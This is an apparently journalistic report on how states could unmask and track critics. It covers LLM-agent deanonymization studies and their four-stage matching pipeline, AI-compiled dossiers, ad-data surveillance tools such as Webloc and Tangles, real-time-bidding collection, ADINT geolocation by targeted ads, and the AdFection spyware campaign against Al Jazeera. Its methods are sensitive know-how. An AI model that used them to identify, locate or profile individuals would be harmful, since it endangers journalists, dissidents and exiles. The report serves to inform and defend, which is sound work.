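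*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether language models could identify people from the text of their posts. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities could be checked. A model summarised what each user had written and removed names, usernames and links, but left in details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to name the person.

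The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 profiles (67%) and gave 25 wrong names. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified 25% to 52% of people, with precision of 72% to 90%.

The researchers also tested the agent on transcripts of real interviews with 125 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. They had no official list to check against, so the true number is uncertain.

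A second experiment used a more controlled system and started from the other end. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, as someone might who knows a suspect's name and wants to find their secret account. The system worked in four stages:

- **Extract:** a language model condenses each person's posts or profile into a summary of what they reveal, such as jobs, places and interests.
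- **Search:** software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and shortlists the accounts whose numbers are closest.
- **Reason:** a model compares the shortlisted accounts with the person and either picks one or declines.
- **Calibrate:** the system gives each match a confidence score, and the researchers discard matches below a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold gives fewer wrong matches but misses more people. The table shows what share of the 987 people each method found (recall) when 90% or 99% of its matches were correct (precision). The older method adapts the Netflix attack.

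| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the best version found about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. The older method found one person. Much of that gap exists because the older method cannot process written text, so the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no facts about things such as cities, employers and programming languages. The gap is smaller on data that suits the older approach. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, March 2026) reports that AI agents identified 79.2% of people from sparse Netflix ratings, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

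### When the right person may not be there

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles were probably easier to identify than average. Someone who links a pseudonymous account to their CV has not tried hard to stay anonymous, and may have mentioned their job, city and projects freely. Any such details remain in their posts after the link is removed. The 67% and 45.1% figures are therefore likely too high for careful people.

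The system also finds a smaller share of people as the number of candidate accounts grows. At 90% precision, it found 68.3% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extended the trend to estimate that it would find 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million, but nobody has tested it at those sizes.

In most of the tests, the right account was always among the candidates. An investigator usually cannot know that, and a system that names someone anyway will produce false matches. Let π be the chance that the person sought is among the candidates. Let T be the share of people present whom the system finds, M the share of people present whom it mistakes for someone else, and F the share of absent people for whom it still names somebody. Then:

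precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

If very few of the people sought are present, π is tiny and the last term dominates, which is the base-rate problem again. The researchers calculated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of those present at 90% precision.

That estimate deserves caution because the test included only about 5,000 absent people, while 90% precision in those conditions requires the system to wrongly name at most about one absent person in a million. If it wrongly named one in 10,000, the test would more likely than not have shown no errors, yet only about 8% of the names it gave in those conditions would be right.

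### Writing under a pseudonym

Lermen and colleagues list surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists among the possible uses of their method. Their web agent costs $1 to $4 per account, so running it on 10,000 pseudonymous accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. A government could easily afford that, but it could not spare an investigator for several hours on every account.

How many dissidents the agent could find depends partly on what information it can compare them with. Hacker News users often have public careers, but a student or factory worker may have no page for a web search to find. A state could use its own employment, university and residence records instead, although the researchers did not test this. It may also have fewer candidates to search, such as when an embassy suspects one of 1,000 exiles in a city, compared with 89,000 accounts. The experiments suggest that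 a smaller pool makes the right person easier to find.

People are also easier to identify when they write more and cover more subjects. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them using only the films and the opinions about them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. A dissident who posts only short notices about protests reveals much less than one who also chats about work, family and films from the same account.

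People who publish a lot under their own names may be identifiable from their anonymous writing even if they leave out personal details. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Iyyer, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could identify a writer from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. The model correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, and gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Accuracy depended on how much of the writer's work the model had probably seen in training. A columnist who also writes anonymously is therefore more exposed than someone who has never published under their real name.

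Once an investigator has a name, AI can help find out more. 爱范儿's Chinese article *AI 已经能开盒所有人* ("AI can already dox everyone", 2026) reports that researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR had an AI agent compile files on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read their whole file rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. A table of advertising IDs could then connect the name to a phone, and the phone to the places where its owner sleeps and meets other people.

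Opening a new account may not break the link to an old one. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and searched for each user among 10,000 later profiles. They matched about a third of the users, and 99% of those matches were correct. These users had no reason to change their writing style or topics, but a dissident starting again under a new name would have to change both to avoid being matched.

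## How do governments obtain advertising and platform data?

A government can buy data, collect it from advertising auctions, order a company to hand it over, get it from an insider, or steal it. Its options depend largely on whether it has power over the company that holds the data. Russian investigators can give orders to VK, a Russian social network, but not to the American maker of a weather app on an exile's phone in Berlin. To track that phone, they would have to get the data in one of the other ways.

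| Route | Cost | What the government gets | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from a broker or surveillance company | Nothing for a sample, up to millions of dollars a year for a search tool | Movements of phones in many countries, sometimes going back years | Contracts and invoices, but nothing on the phone |
| Collecting bid requests | Setting up and running a company that buys advertising | A live feed of who is using which app or page, and often roughly where | A company name on an auction's list of buyers |
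| Ordering a company to hand data over | Little money, but it takes legal power over the company | Named accounts, messages, searches and logins | A request in the company's files, which the law may keep secret |
| Using insiders or theft | A bribe or a break-in, and the risk of exposure | Whatever the insider or thief can reach | Access logs, if anyone checks them |

### Buying from brokers

The first confirmation that US agencies bought phone data came in February 2020, when Byron Tau reported in the Wall Street Journal that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was tracking immigrants with location data from ordinary apps, such as games and weather apps. Later investigations found many more buyers, including a military unit that conducts drone strikes, according to Citizen Lab. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, March 2026) describes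 an internal government document showing that the US border agency, Customs and Border Protection, had also bought phone data. Some of that data came from real-time bidding, according to a summary on the technology news site LWN.

Companies that sell advertising data do not always know who the customer is. Mike Yeagley, the contractor who helped bring this data into US intelligence, explained his method in AdExchanger's *How US Intelligence Agencies Buy And Use Programmatic Data For Surveillance*. He told companies that he wanted to detect audiences for purposes such as humanitarian work with refugees, and did not mention the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon. The data appealed to officials partly because they could map locations without spending tens of millions of dollars on new satellite tracking.

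Yeagley also said that when a target stopped using a phone, the agencies followed the devices of the target's wife, children and drivers instead. When several devices previously seen at one safe house appeared together at a new address, analysts concluded that it was another safe house. The same method would work on an organiser who leaves their phone at home but travels with a relative who carries one.

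Few police forces have the staff to process billions of raw records, so surveillance companies sell the data inside search tools. Researchers know the most about one called Webloc.

### What Webloc can search

The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced Webloc in 2020. In 2023, Cobwebs merged with Penlink, a US surveillance company that now sells Webloc. Citizen Lab worked out how Webloc works from a leaked proposal to El Salvador's police, a technical specification in Vietnamese, release notes, contracts and a 2025 Penlink brochure.

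The February 2021 proposal advertises location records from 500 million phones and other devices worldwide. The records update every four to 24 hours, and a 2023 US contract document promises three years of past records. These are the seller's figures, and Citizen Lab could not establish how many devices Webloc covers today.

One screenshot shows a man in Abu Dhabi with 141 apps on his phone. Over five days, Webloc had recorded 81 sets of GPS coordinates for him, and had located him another 110 times from nearby Wi-Fi networks. An analyst can search such records in several ways:

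- Draw an area on the map and list every phone recorded there during a chosen period.
- Find phones that were in two or more areas. A sample search of parts of Italy and Romania returned 1,433 location records and picked out two phones seen in both countries.
- Enter a known advertising ID and see where that phone has been, with a heat map of its days and nights.
- Look for phones whose owners may be connected because they have visited the same places.
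- Set an alert for when a watched phone goes somewhere new, or a new phone enters a watched area.

An analyst investigating a demonstration could list the phones recorded in the square, then look up where each one spent the night. Webloc shows advertising IDs rather than names, but the proposal to El Salvador's police treats identifying the owners as essential and explains how to find their homes and workplaces. It also notes that a Wi-Fi network's name can contain a surname, and suggests sending "ground forces" to places linked to a suspect.

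Citizen Lab could not determine where Webloc's data comes from now. In 2021 the data included the names of Wi-Fi networks, which an SDK inside an app can read but bidders in an ad auction do not receive. It also included age, gender and advertising segments, which buyers often get from auctions. This suggests that the 2021 data came from SDKs, possibly combined with auction data.

Penlink disputes parts of this account. It told Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only locations tied to device identifiers, with no age, gender or interests. It said the providers of the location data get users' consent through SDKs and filter out sensitive places. Citizen Lab could not verify these claims, and the 2025 brochure says Webloc "generates demographic insights". CPJ asked Penlink in 2026 whether its products use auction data and did not get a direct answer. Removing hospitals, schools and religious buildings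 would not hide where a person sleeps, even if the filter works as Penlink says.

### Tangles, the other half of the product

Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a tool for searching social media and the rest of the web. An analyst enters a name, email address, phone number or username, and Tangles finds matching accounts and shows what their owners post, whom they interact with and which events they attend. It also covers Telegram groups, VK and the Chinese network Weibo, and can search for a person by photograph. The same analyst can therefore use Tangles to look up what a critic writes and Webloc to look up which phones were near the critic's home.

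A leaked Cobwebs training manual from 2020 used Black Lives Matter groups, protesters and a journalist as example targets. Two years later, after the presidency had changed hands, another manual explained how to target people who had protested on January 6th. The US Department of Homeland Security used Cobwebs' Tangles software to compile dossiers on protesters in 2020.

### Who bought it, and for how much

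Citizen Lab found published prices for several contracts. Most of them cover more than one product, so they don't show what Webloc costs alone.

| Buyer | Products | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Tangles and Webloc | September 2025 to September 2026 | Up to $2.3 million |
| El Salvador's National Civil Police | Tangles, Webloc and Lynx, a tool for running fake accounts | 2021 to early 2022 | $680,000 |
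| Texas Department of Public Safety | Tangles, Webloc and Lynx | One year from 2021 | $198,000 |
| Dallas police | Cobwebs software, including Webloc in 2025 | Three years from 2025 | $303,963 |
| Pinal County sheriff, Arizona | Tangles and Webloc | 2022 and 2023 | About $90,000 |

Texas later signed a five-year, $5.3 million contract for 230 Tangles users. That is about $4,600 per user per year, which a rural sheriff or a poor country's security service can afford.

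ICE was buying phone location data by 2019 and said it had stopped using it in late 2023, but its current contract began less than two years later. Other US customers include the Navy's intelligence office, an Army command and police in Los Angeles, Baltimore County and Durham, North Carolina. In Los Angeles, police queries on the Cobwebs system rose from 136 in 2022 to 1,319 in 2023. Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought the system to investigate sex trafficking, then used it to investigate cigarette thefts and monitor protests during visits by presidential candidates.

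Hungary was the first confirmed buyer in Europe. Szabolcs Panyi of the investigative outlet VSquare, working with Citizen Lab, found that domestic intelligence had used Webloc since at least 2022. In March 2026, Hungary's surveillance service bought new licences, six for Webloc and dozens for Tangles, to distribute to other agencies. Each Webloc licence lets an analyst search the whole dataset. Hungarian intelligence agencies do not need a judge's approval to collect information, and sources close to them told VSquare they feared the tools could be used against journalists and the opposition. Also in March 2026, the government filed espionage charges against Panyi over a different investigation.

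El Salvador's police used the products from January 2021 until at least January 2022. During roughly the same period, someone used Pegasus spyware to spy on at least 22 staff members of the news site El Faro. Citizen Lab does not report that anyone used Webloc on them.

### What 96 requests for information revealed

Citizen Lab also sent 96 freedom of information requests to six EU bodies and authorities in 14 European countries. No agency confirmed using Webloc. Some, including Poland's national police and four Danish government departments, said they did not have it. Authorities in five countries did not reply. Europol, the EU's police agency, confirmed that it held documents about Webloc but refused to release even their titles.

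All 44 UK police forces replied. Five said they held no relevant information, and 39 would neither confirm nor deny it. Gwent Police, one of the 39, first confirmed that it held information, then withdrew that answer. Citizen Lab considers it suggestive that only some forces could deny holding information. But a national police unit had given the forces a standard reply, and a force that used it would have refused to confirm or deny even if it did not have Webloc.

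The UK Home Office denied having products from five competing companies, including Babel Street and Rayzone, but would neither confirm nor deny having Webloc. Since it answered about the other companies, it probably doesn't refuse all such questions on principle.

Later reporting supports some of Citizen Lab's suspicions. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) reports that Austria's interior ministry has been confirmed as a customer since April, and that Bloomberg found other customers in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Citizen Lab had already found servers in Mexico, Singapore and the Netherlands with names that suggested Webloc.

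The sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are hard to reconcile with what Penlink told CPJ in July 2026. The company said that it vets customers outside the United States and refuses to work with countries that have a history of disregarding civil liberties. Its licence also forbids customers to use its products to abuse human rights, which the company said includes targeting journalists. Mackay gives no dates for the sales, so Cobwebs may have made them before the merger.

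The known customers are concentrated in the United States, partly because US agencies publish contracts and answer records requests. People being tracked are unlikely to find out, because this kind of tracking "doesn't leave a trace on the phone like spyware would", the technologist Jurre van Bergen told CPJ. Court files may not reveal it either. Nearly 20 Texas sheriff's offices had a login to Tangles, but when the Texas Observer asked 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers whether they had seen it mentioned in court records, none offered an example.

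### Joining the auctions

A surveillance company can also collect bid requests itself, without a broker, if it connects to the auctions as a buyer. It can do this by running a demand-side platform, the software that bids on behalf of advertisers. Rayzone, an Israeli surveillance company, got direct access this way, according to a 2023 Bloomberg report cited in Pixel Envy's *Real-Time Bidding Is a Surveillance Dream*. Others have set up shell advertising companies.

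Hazelrig (2023), in *Surveillance Technologies Are Imbedded Into the Fabric of Modern Life*, cites an estimate that ad auctions expose an average American's online activity and location 747 times a day. Google sends auction data to 2,051 entities and Microsoft to 1,647, according to ICCL figures reported by CyberInsider. With so many recipients, an exchange would have trouble spotting a buyer that was there only to collect data.

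Patternz, another tool built on auction data, supposedly covers five billion people. That is ten times the number of devices Cobwebs claimed for Webloc, though it may include several IDs for the same person. Patternz's maker, ISA, says the tool shows a person's current location, their movements over several months and whom they often meet, and can identify their children and co-workers. Private Internet Access' *Real-Time Bidding Is Bad for Your Privacy* recounts that ICCL found these claims in ISA's marketing.

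In October 2026, the security company TrendAI found that one bidder had won 12.9% of the advertisements aimed at users of Starlink, the satellite internet service, in TrendAI's data, against a baseline of 2.6%. *Alleged spy firm won ad auctions for Starlink users in 105 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six sources told Reuters the bidder was Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising company. TrendAI's researchers thought the likely purpose was to track users, according to TechCentral's *How online ads were used to hunt Starlink users* (2026). Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* describes Discover-Tech as helping spyware companies track and hack devices.

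The bidding figures alone do not prove surveillance, since an ordinary advertiser might also want customers who can afford satellite internet. But some of the countries ban Starlink, as Tom's Hardware's *Israeli ad tech firm tied to suspected Starlink tracking effort, report claims* notes. People who use it there are bypassing the state's network, so the police could be interested in them for that alone.

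These companies are part of a growing market where governments without their own advertising company can buy ad-based surveillance. Le Monde counted at least 15 vendors, some of them in the EU, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How smartphone advertising data is being used to spy on you*. They promise to locate a target to within metres in almost real time. Hazelrig warns that these vendors tend to sell indiscriminately or through proxy companies, especially in the Middle East, Africa and the developing world.

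### Auction data in Russia and China

ICCL examined tens of thousands of pages of auction data before reporting in 2023 that such data reaches Russia and China. It also found that buyers could target US military personnel and political decision-makers. A Chinese advertising company can join the auctions for ordinary commercial reasons and the state can demand the data afterwards, so ICCL's argument does not depend on spies taking part.

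Six US senators asked Google and other advertising companies in April 2021 how foreign governments might obtain and exploit advertising data, according to Adalytics' *Is Google sharing data from Americans and Europeans with sanctioned Russian adtech*. One of them, Ron Wyden, later told ProPublica that Google had refused to say whether companies in Russia and China could get Americans' data. In 2022, Adalytics alleged that Google was sharing auction data with RuTarget, an advertising company owned by Russia's largest state bank. Google said it stopped in response.

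Google rejects ICCL's conclusions. MediaPost's *Privacy Watchdog Issues New Warnings About Real-Time Bidding* reports Google's claims that it has not sent bid requests to bidders based in Russia since early 2022 and does not share precise location, race, religion or browsing history with buyers. In The Irish Times' *Privacy groups accuse Google of leaking data to China* (2025), a spokesperson said that, under restrictions introduced in 2024, Google never sends data tied to a specific user in the US to "known entities" connected to China.

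That assurance does not contradict what ICCL found in 2023, because the restrictions on China came after its reports. The restrictions cover users in the US, so they do not protect a Uyghur or Hong Kong exile in Europe. They also apply only to companies that Google knows are connected to China, and another buyer could pass the data on. According to Pixel Envy, the advertising industry's own standards body admitted in 2018 that no technical measure can control what a company does with the data once it has it.

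Even small gaps in Google's system matter because of its scale. It runs on 33.7 million websites, 92% of Android apps and 77% of iPhone apps, according to EPIC's *Google and CEO Sundar Pichai Under Fire for Sending Americans’ Data* (2025). Other exchanges set their own rules. However, ICCL's evidence concerns only which companies receive the data. Showing that an intelligence service had used the data to find a critic abroad would require evidence from inside that service.

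### Ordering a company to hand data over

Governments usually get better data by ordering a platform to hand it over than by buying it. A platform has records of which account belongs to which phone number, what the owner searched for and whom they wrote to, so investigators have much less to infer or re-identify.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. Russia's Yarovaya laws, passed in 2016, require telephone companies and many online services to store users' messages for up to six months and give them to the security services. Private Internet Access writes that intelligence services in both countries can demand any data a company brings there.

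These laws don't show how often agencies use them. China's duty of secrecy makes this especially hard to find out, because a company that complied could break the law by telling the user. Agencies spend little to get the data, since companies already collect and store it for their own business.

Democratic governments can order companies to hand over data too, usually with a warrant. Penlink built its business on this long before it sold Webloc. Its PLX software helps police wiretap people and organise the call records, search histories and login data they get from companies such as Verizon, Google and Facebook. In 2022, Penlink had contracts worth $20 million a year with US federal agencies, according to a Forbes report cited by Citizen Lab.

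A judge can refuse a warrant, and a granted warrant leaves a record with the court and the company that holds the data. An agency that buys the data can avoid both the judge and the record, but whether this is lawful is disputed in Europe and the United States. An agency can also combine bought data with data obtained by warrant. According to a US Navy document, Webloc can import "cellular data dumps", probably records from phone networks, and use them alongside advertising data.

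### Insiders, thieves and fake friends

A government with no power over a foreign platform can recruit someone who works there, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. It can also steal from a data broker, which may hold information on far more people than any one app does but protect it less well than a large platform would.

In January 2025, hackers took location data from Gravy Analytics, a US broker whose subsidiary Venntel had sold phone locations to US government agencies, and published a sample. Gravy's parent company, Unacast, said the intruder had used a misappropriated key to its Amazon cloud storage. Unacast learned of the theft from the hackers, whereas a state that wanted the data for its own use would have had no reason to tell anyone.

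The leaked files also listed thousands of apps as sources of such data. 404 Media reported that companies had harvested locations through the auctions from users of Candy Crush, Tinder, Grindr, a period tracker and various news apps. CPJ notes that the developers may not have known, because a broker can get data from the auctions without putting its own tracking code in the app. Users who checked which companies an app worked with might not have found Gravy listed.

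Investigators can also trick people into giving up data. Cobwebs advertised Lynx as a way to run "virtual agents" on social media. These agents can get into closed groups that Tangles cannot search. Facebook's owner, Meta, banned Cobwebs in 2021 and said Cobwebs' customers had used fake accounts to join closed communities and trick people into revealing personal information. Their targets often included activists, opposition politicians and officials in Hong Kong and Mexico. Cobwebs called the report false and said, "We do not provide avatars." But the proposal to El Salvador's police, dated February 2021, lists "avatar management" among the features.

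Another Cobwebs product, Trapdoor, helped customers send links to fake web pages that could record passwords. Someone with a critic's password can read the account without asking the platform for data. Citizen Lab found Trapdoor login pages on servers in Kenya and Indonesia in March 2026 but could not identify any customers. Penlink says Citizen Lab's report describes products that no longer exist, but has not named them.

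Some companies offer to steal data for their customers. A data protection supervisor at Europol told a conference in 2025 that colleagues had shown him a quote in which an Israeli intelligence supplier offered to infiltrate, impersonate and hack to get whatever they needed. His office stopped the purchase.

### When poor data is good enough

Much of the location data on sale is wrong, missing or only a rough estimate from an IP address. Yeagley told AdExchanger that privacy rules from Apple and others had reduced the amount and accuracy of the data, and Hazelrig reports that less data is available from countries covered by the EU's data protection law. Some police buyers make little use of what they buy. Dallas police said Webloc was "not widely used" in the department, and an analyst in Pinal County had used it only a few times.

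Gaps in the data matter most when the government does not know whom it is looking for. Suppose a dataset records each phone on one evening in ten, at random. A search for everyone at an evening rally would miss about nine in ten of the people there. But an agency following one known phone would have a 96% chance of finding it in the data on at least one evening within 30 days (1 − 0.9^30), and could expect to find it on about 110 evenings in three years of data. If the owner is usually at home in the evening, those records are more than enough to find the address.

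In practice, gaps in the data are not random, because a phone whose owner has refused apps access to its location may hardly appear at all, however long the agency waits. A search by place also returns other people's records, which an analyst could more easily ignore if they knew which phone to look for. In Goliad County, Texas, police looking for a driver suspected of smuggling migrants found a shop receipt. An analyst then used Webloc to look for phones recorded at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint, and found six. The sheriff did not say whether they led to an arrest, and if the driver's phone was missing from the data, all six belonged to other people.

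## Can an advertisement itself be used to locate, infect or intimidate someone?

A targeted advertisement can reveal where a particular phone is. Public evidence since October 2026 shows that an advertisement can also infect a device with spyware just by appearing on its screen. Governments have also used advertisements to frighten people, although the best-known campaigns were aimed at migrants rather than critics. Unlike a buyer of location data, who only reads records about a person, an advertiser can put words, pictures and code on that person's screen.

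### Singling out one person

An advertiser who wants to reach one person must describe that person precisely enough to exclude everybody else. *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many Facebook interests this takes. The researchers took the interests Facebook had assigned to 2,390 users, added a user's interests one at a time to the settings for a campaign, and recorded the audience size Facebook predicted each time. Facebook did not give exact figures for very small audiences, so the researchers extended the trend to estimate how many interests would leave only one person.

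Twenty-two interests picked at random from a user's list gave a 90% chance of singling out that user, as did the user's four rarest interests.

A few interests can single someone out because each one narrows the group of people who match them all. If a third of users shared each interest, and the interests were independent, only one person in about 3.5 billion (3^20) would have all 20 in a given set. If one person in 200 shared each interest, only one in 1.6 billion would have all four in a set. Real interests overlap, so each added interest usually excludes fewer people than this.

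The researchers then aimed 21 campaigns at three members of their own team, each using between five and 22 interests. Nine reached only the intended person, including eight of the nine that used at least 18 interests.

Few people could list 18 of someone else's Facebook interests. A partner with access to the account might, and so might a government that had ordered the company to hand over its records. Facebook has also changed its categories since 2021, so the same experiment might not work as well today. But on the open advertising market, a buyer who knows a phone's advertising ID can reach that phone without a list of interests, by bidding only when that ID appears in a bid request.

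### Finding a phone with $1,000 of advertisements

In *Exploring ADINT* (2017), University of Washington researchers Vines, Roesner and Kohno tested what an ordinary advertising customer could learn about a person's movements. They spent about $1,000 with a company that buys advertising space in apps, and targeted test phones whose advertising IDs they knew. They set up a grid of advertisements across part of Seattle, each shown at only one location. When the company reported that it had shown one of them to a phone, the researchers knew where that phone was.

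Advertisements could be used to locate a phone to within about eight metres. The owner had to have a suitable app open and stay in one place for about four minutes, but did not have to click on anything. This was enough to follow a morning commute and to find out when someone arrived at a chosen address. The ad reports also showed which apps the phone was using, which could reveal the owner's religion or sexuality.

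The method misses a person who walks past a building with their phone in their pocket, and it cannot show where anyone was before the ad campaign began. A tool such as Webloc can search years of past movements, but a police force has to sign a contract to use it. The Washington researchers needed only an account and a deposit that a jealous partner or a small political group could afford.

The researchers also had to know the phone's advertising ID first. An attacker could get it if the owner clicked on an advertisement or used a Wi-Fi network the attacker controlled. Companies now also sell tables that link these IDs to names.

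Vines told CPJ in late 2025 that advertisers still had "high demand" for very precise location targeting, and that the ability to use the system this way had not fundamentally changed. This is an informed opinion, as he did not report repeating the experiment. Since 2021, most iPhone users have refused to let apps track them, and Google says it gives bidders only a rough location. The method would probably miss more people today, but it could still work on an Android phone whose owner uses apps that share exact coordinates with less careful companies.

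### Spyware companies start selling infected advertisements

Criminals have long hidden harmful code in advertisements, a practice called malvertising, usually to infect as many computers as possible. Targeted advertising lets spyware companies choose a single computer to infect.

The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the company Insanet had developed a way to deliver spyware through advertising networks. According to The Conversation's *Spyware can infect your phone or computer via the ads you see*, Haaretz also found that there was no defence against the spyware and that the Israeli government had given Insanet permission to sell it. CPJ says Haaretz found that at least two other Israeli firms had developed products similar to Aladdin, an advertising-based system from the spyware group Intellexa.

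In December 2025, Amnesty International's Security Lab published findings from leaked Intellexa documents. The findings described Aladdin as a system that could select a target by public IP address, the number that a home or office network shows to the rest of the internet. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*, Amnesty reported that, according to company materials, the target only had to view the advertisement. The security company Recorded Future identified two businesses, apparently in advertising, that might be connected to Aladdin.

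Omer Benjakob, the Haaretz reporter who broke the story of these products, described the process to CPJ in general terms. The attacker finds the target's advertising ID, sets up a campaign that will reach their device, and waits for the target to open a page or app that shows the advertisement. Benjakob and the technologist Jurre van Bergen thought that spyware companies had turned to advertising as a cheaper option because Apple and Google had made phones more secure, which raised the price of the undisclosed software flaws that spyware relies on.

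These reports showed what companies were offering, but a sales document does not prove that a product works or that anyone has used it. Benjakob and van Bergen both said that no infection of this kind had been publicly confirmed, and CPJ repeated this in August 2026. Mike Yeagley, the contractor who had helped US agencies use advertising data, thought that infection through an advertisement alone was a "low probability". He thought it was easier to study someone through commercial data and then trick them into clicking a link.

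### The attack on Al Jazeera

Citizen Lab published the first confirmed case on 15 October 2026. It found that somebody had used advertisements to put spyware on devices at Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based news network, in 2024 and 2025. Some of the attacks had therefore already happened when experts were saying no case was known. Researchers call the technique AdFection.

The spyware was zero-click, meaning it could take over a device without the owner tapping or opening anything. Budington and Klosowski (2026), in *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next*, call the attack the first of its kind because it combined two existing techniques, zero-click spyware and malvertising, and used advertising data to choose the victims.

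Candiru, an Israeli spyware maker that now operates as Integrity Labs, made the software. The US government had blacklisted it in 2021 for allegedly supplying spyware that customers used against officials, journalists and activists. The advertisements came from Discover-Tech, the Israeli company that TrendAI had linked to unusual bidding for Starlink users.

Discover-Tech ran a platform called Controlium, which let customers choose a person by advertising ID, cookie or IP address and send them what it called a "controlled ad", according to Kaňuchová (2026) in *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising*. An attacker could use an IP address to target a newsroom without knowing the staff's names, because everyone in an office may share the same address.

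The advertisement often showed an ordinary product, such as a phone or earphones. When it appeared, it contacted Discover-Tech's server, which checked whether the viewer was a target. If so, the server sent code that started the infection. Most viewers were not targets, and the server sent them nothing more. The advertising exchanges never handled the harmful code, so checking the advertisement in advance would not have revealed it.

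Someone who receives a suspicious phishing message can forward its link to an expert. These advertisements left no such link, and the researchers could confirm the attack only because Al Jazeera gave them its network logs. An exile working alone on a laptop would probably have no such logs, so the fact that only one victim was confirmed does not show that there were few others.

### How strong the evidence is

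The logs repeatedly showed a device contacting Discover-Tech, then a Candiru server that checked the device, then another that controlled the spyware. The researchers also recovered a file from an infected Windows computer containing the addresses of servers that matched Candiru's known pattern. They compared the sample with a Candiru attack they had captured in 2021, according to EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026).

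Discover-Tech had also left much of its own system open to the internet. It exposed Controlium's source code through the login page, along with login records and nearly four billion records of its bids. *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) separates what the researchers observed from what they inferred.

| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
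| Advertisements led Al Jazeera devices to Candiru's servers | Al Jazeera's network logs and a file from an infected device | Observed directly |
| Candiru's spyware was behind the attack | Servers and code that match earlier Candiru attacks | Concluded "with high confidence" |
| Particular Controlium users worked for Candiru or two other companies, Bindecy and Intelos | Exposed records from the platform | Inferred |
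| Candiru was profiling the millions of users whom the advertisements sent to certain domains | Traffic to those domains | Inferred |
| Discover-Tech's main purpose was to connect spyware companies with advertising | Its platform, its associates and a lack of legitimate business | Inferred |

The last inference rests partly on who was behind the company. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* reports finding no evidence that Discover-Tech did any legitimate advertising. Eric Banoun, who sat on its board from 2020 to 2025, had co-founded two surveillance firms with close ties to major spyware vendors. One shareholder was a company linked to Sara Hamou, who had managed Intellexa's network of companies. A Greek court sentenced her to eight years in prison over a spyware scandal in Greece, and the sentence is pending appeal.

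The attribution to Candiru does not show which customer chose Al Jazeera as a target. *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab traced Controlium logins to Israel, Europe and the Gulf, but a login from one of those places does not prove that a government there ordered this attack.

News reports also disagree about what the number 45 refers to. Kaňuchová and EconoTimes write that at least 45 Al Jazeera devices were targeted, and EconoTimes adds that this is not a count of confirmed infections. Reuters reports 45 "compromised" Windows devices. CBC News, quoted in *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026), describes at least 45 devices as infected. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) refers to 45 journalists.

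On a cautious reading, the attackers targeted at least 45 devices and infected some of them. The number of people is probably different, because one journalist may use two computers and some devices may belong to staff who are not journalists. Citizen Lab still has high confidence in the main finding that infections took place.

### Millions of people who were not infected

Between March and June 2026, Discover-Tech bid on about 3.77 billion opportunities to show an advertisement and won roughly 442 million, or 12% of them. Its advertisements appeared on more than 120,000 websites and in 75,000 apps. Reuters also reports that Confiant, an advertising security company that investigated Discover-Tech separately, estimated that Discover-Tech showed at least 10 million advertisements a day and had probably reached hundreds of millions of people since its founding.

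Those wins amount to only about 3.6 million a day, so the exposed records may cover only part of the company's activity. Very few of the people who saw its advertisements were likely to be infected. Confiant said it could tie only a tiny fraction of the advertisements to Candiru.

The rest could still be useful for surveillance. Discover-Tech could use each advertisement to see which device was viewing which page. Jerome Dangu, Confiant's co-founder, told Reuters that Discover-Tech's advertisements appeared on almost any Palestinian website, giving the company "a very complete visibility on the digital activities of an entire country". An opposition site that accepted ordinary advertising could have unknowingly exposed its readers to the company.

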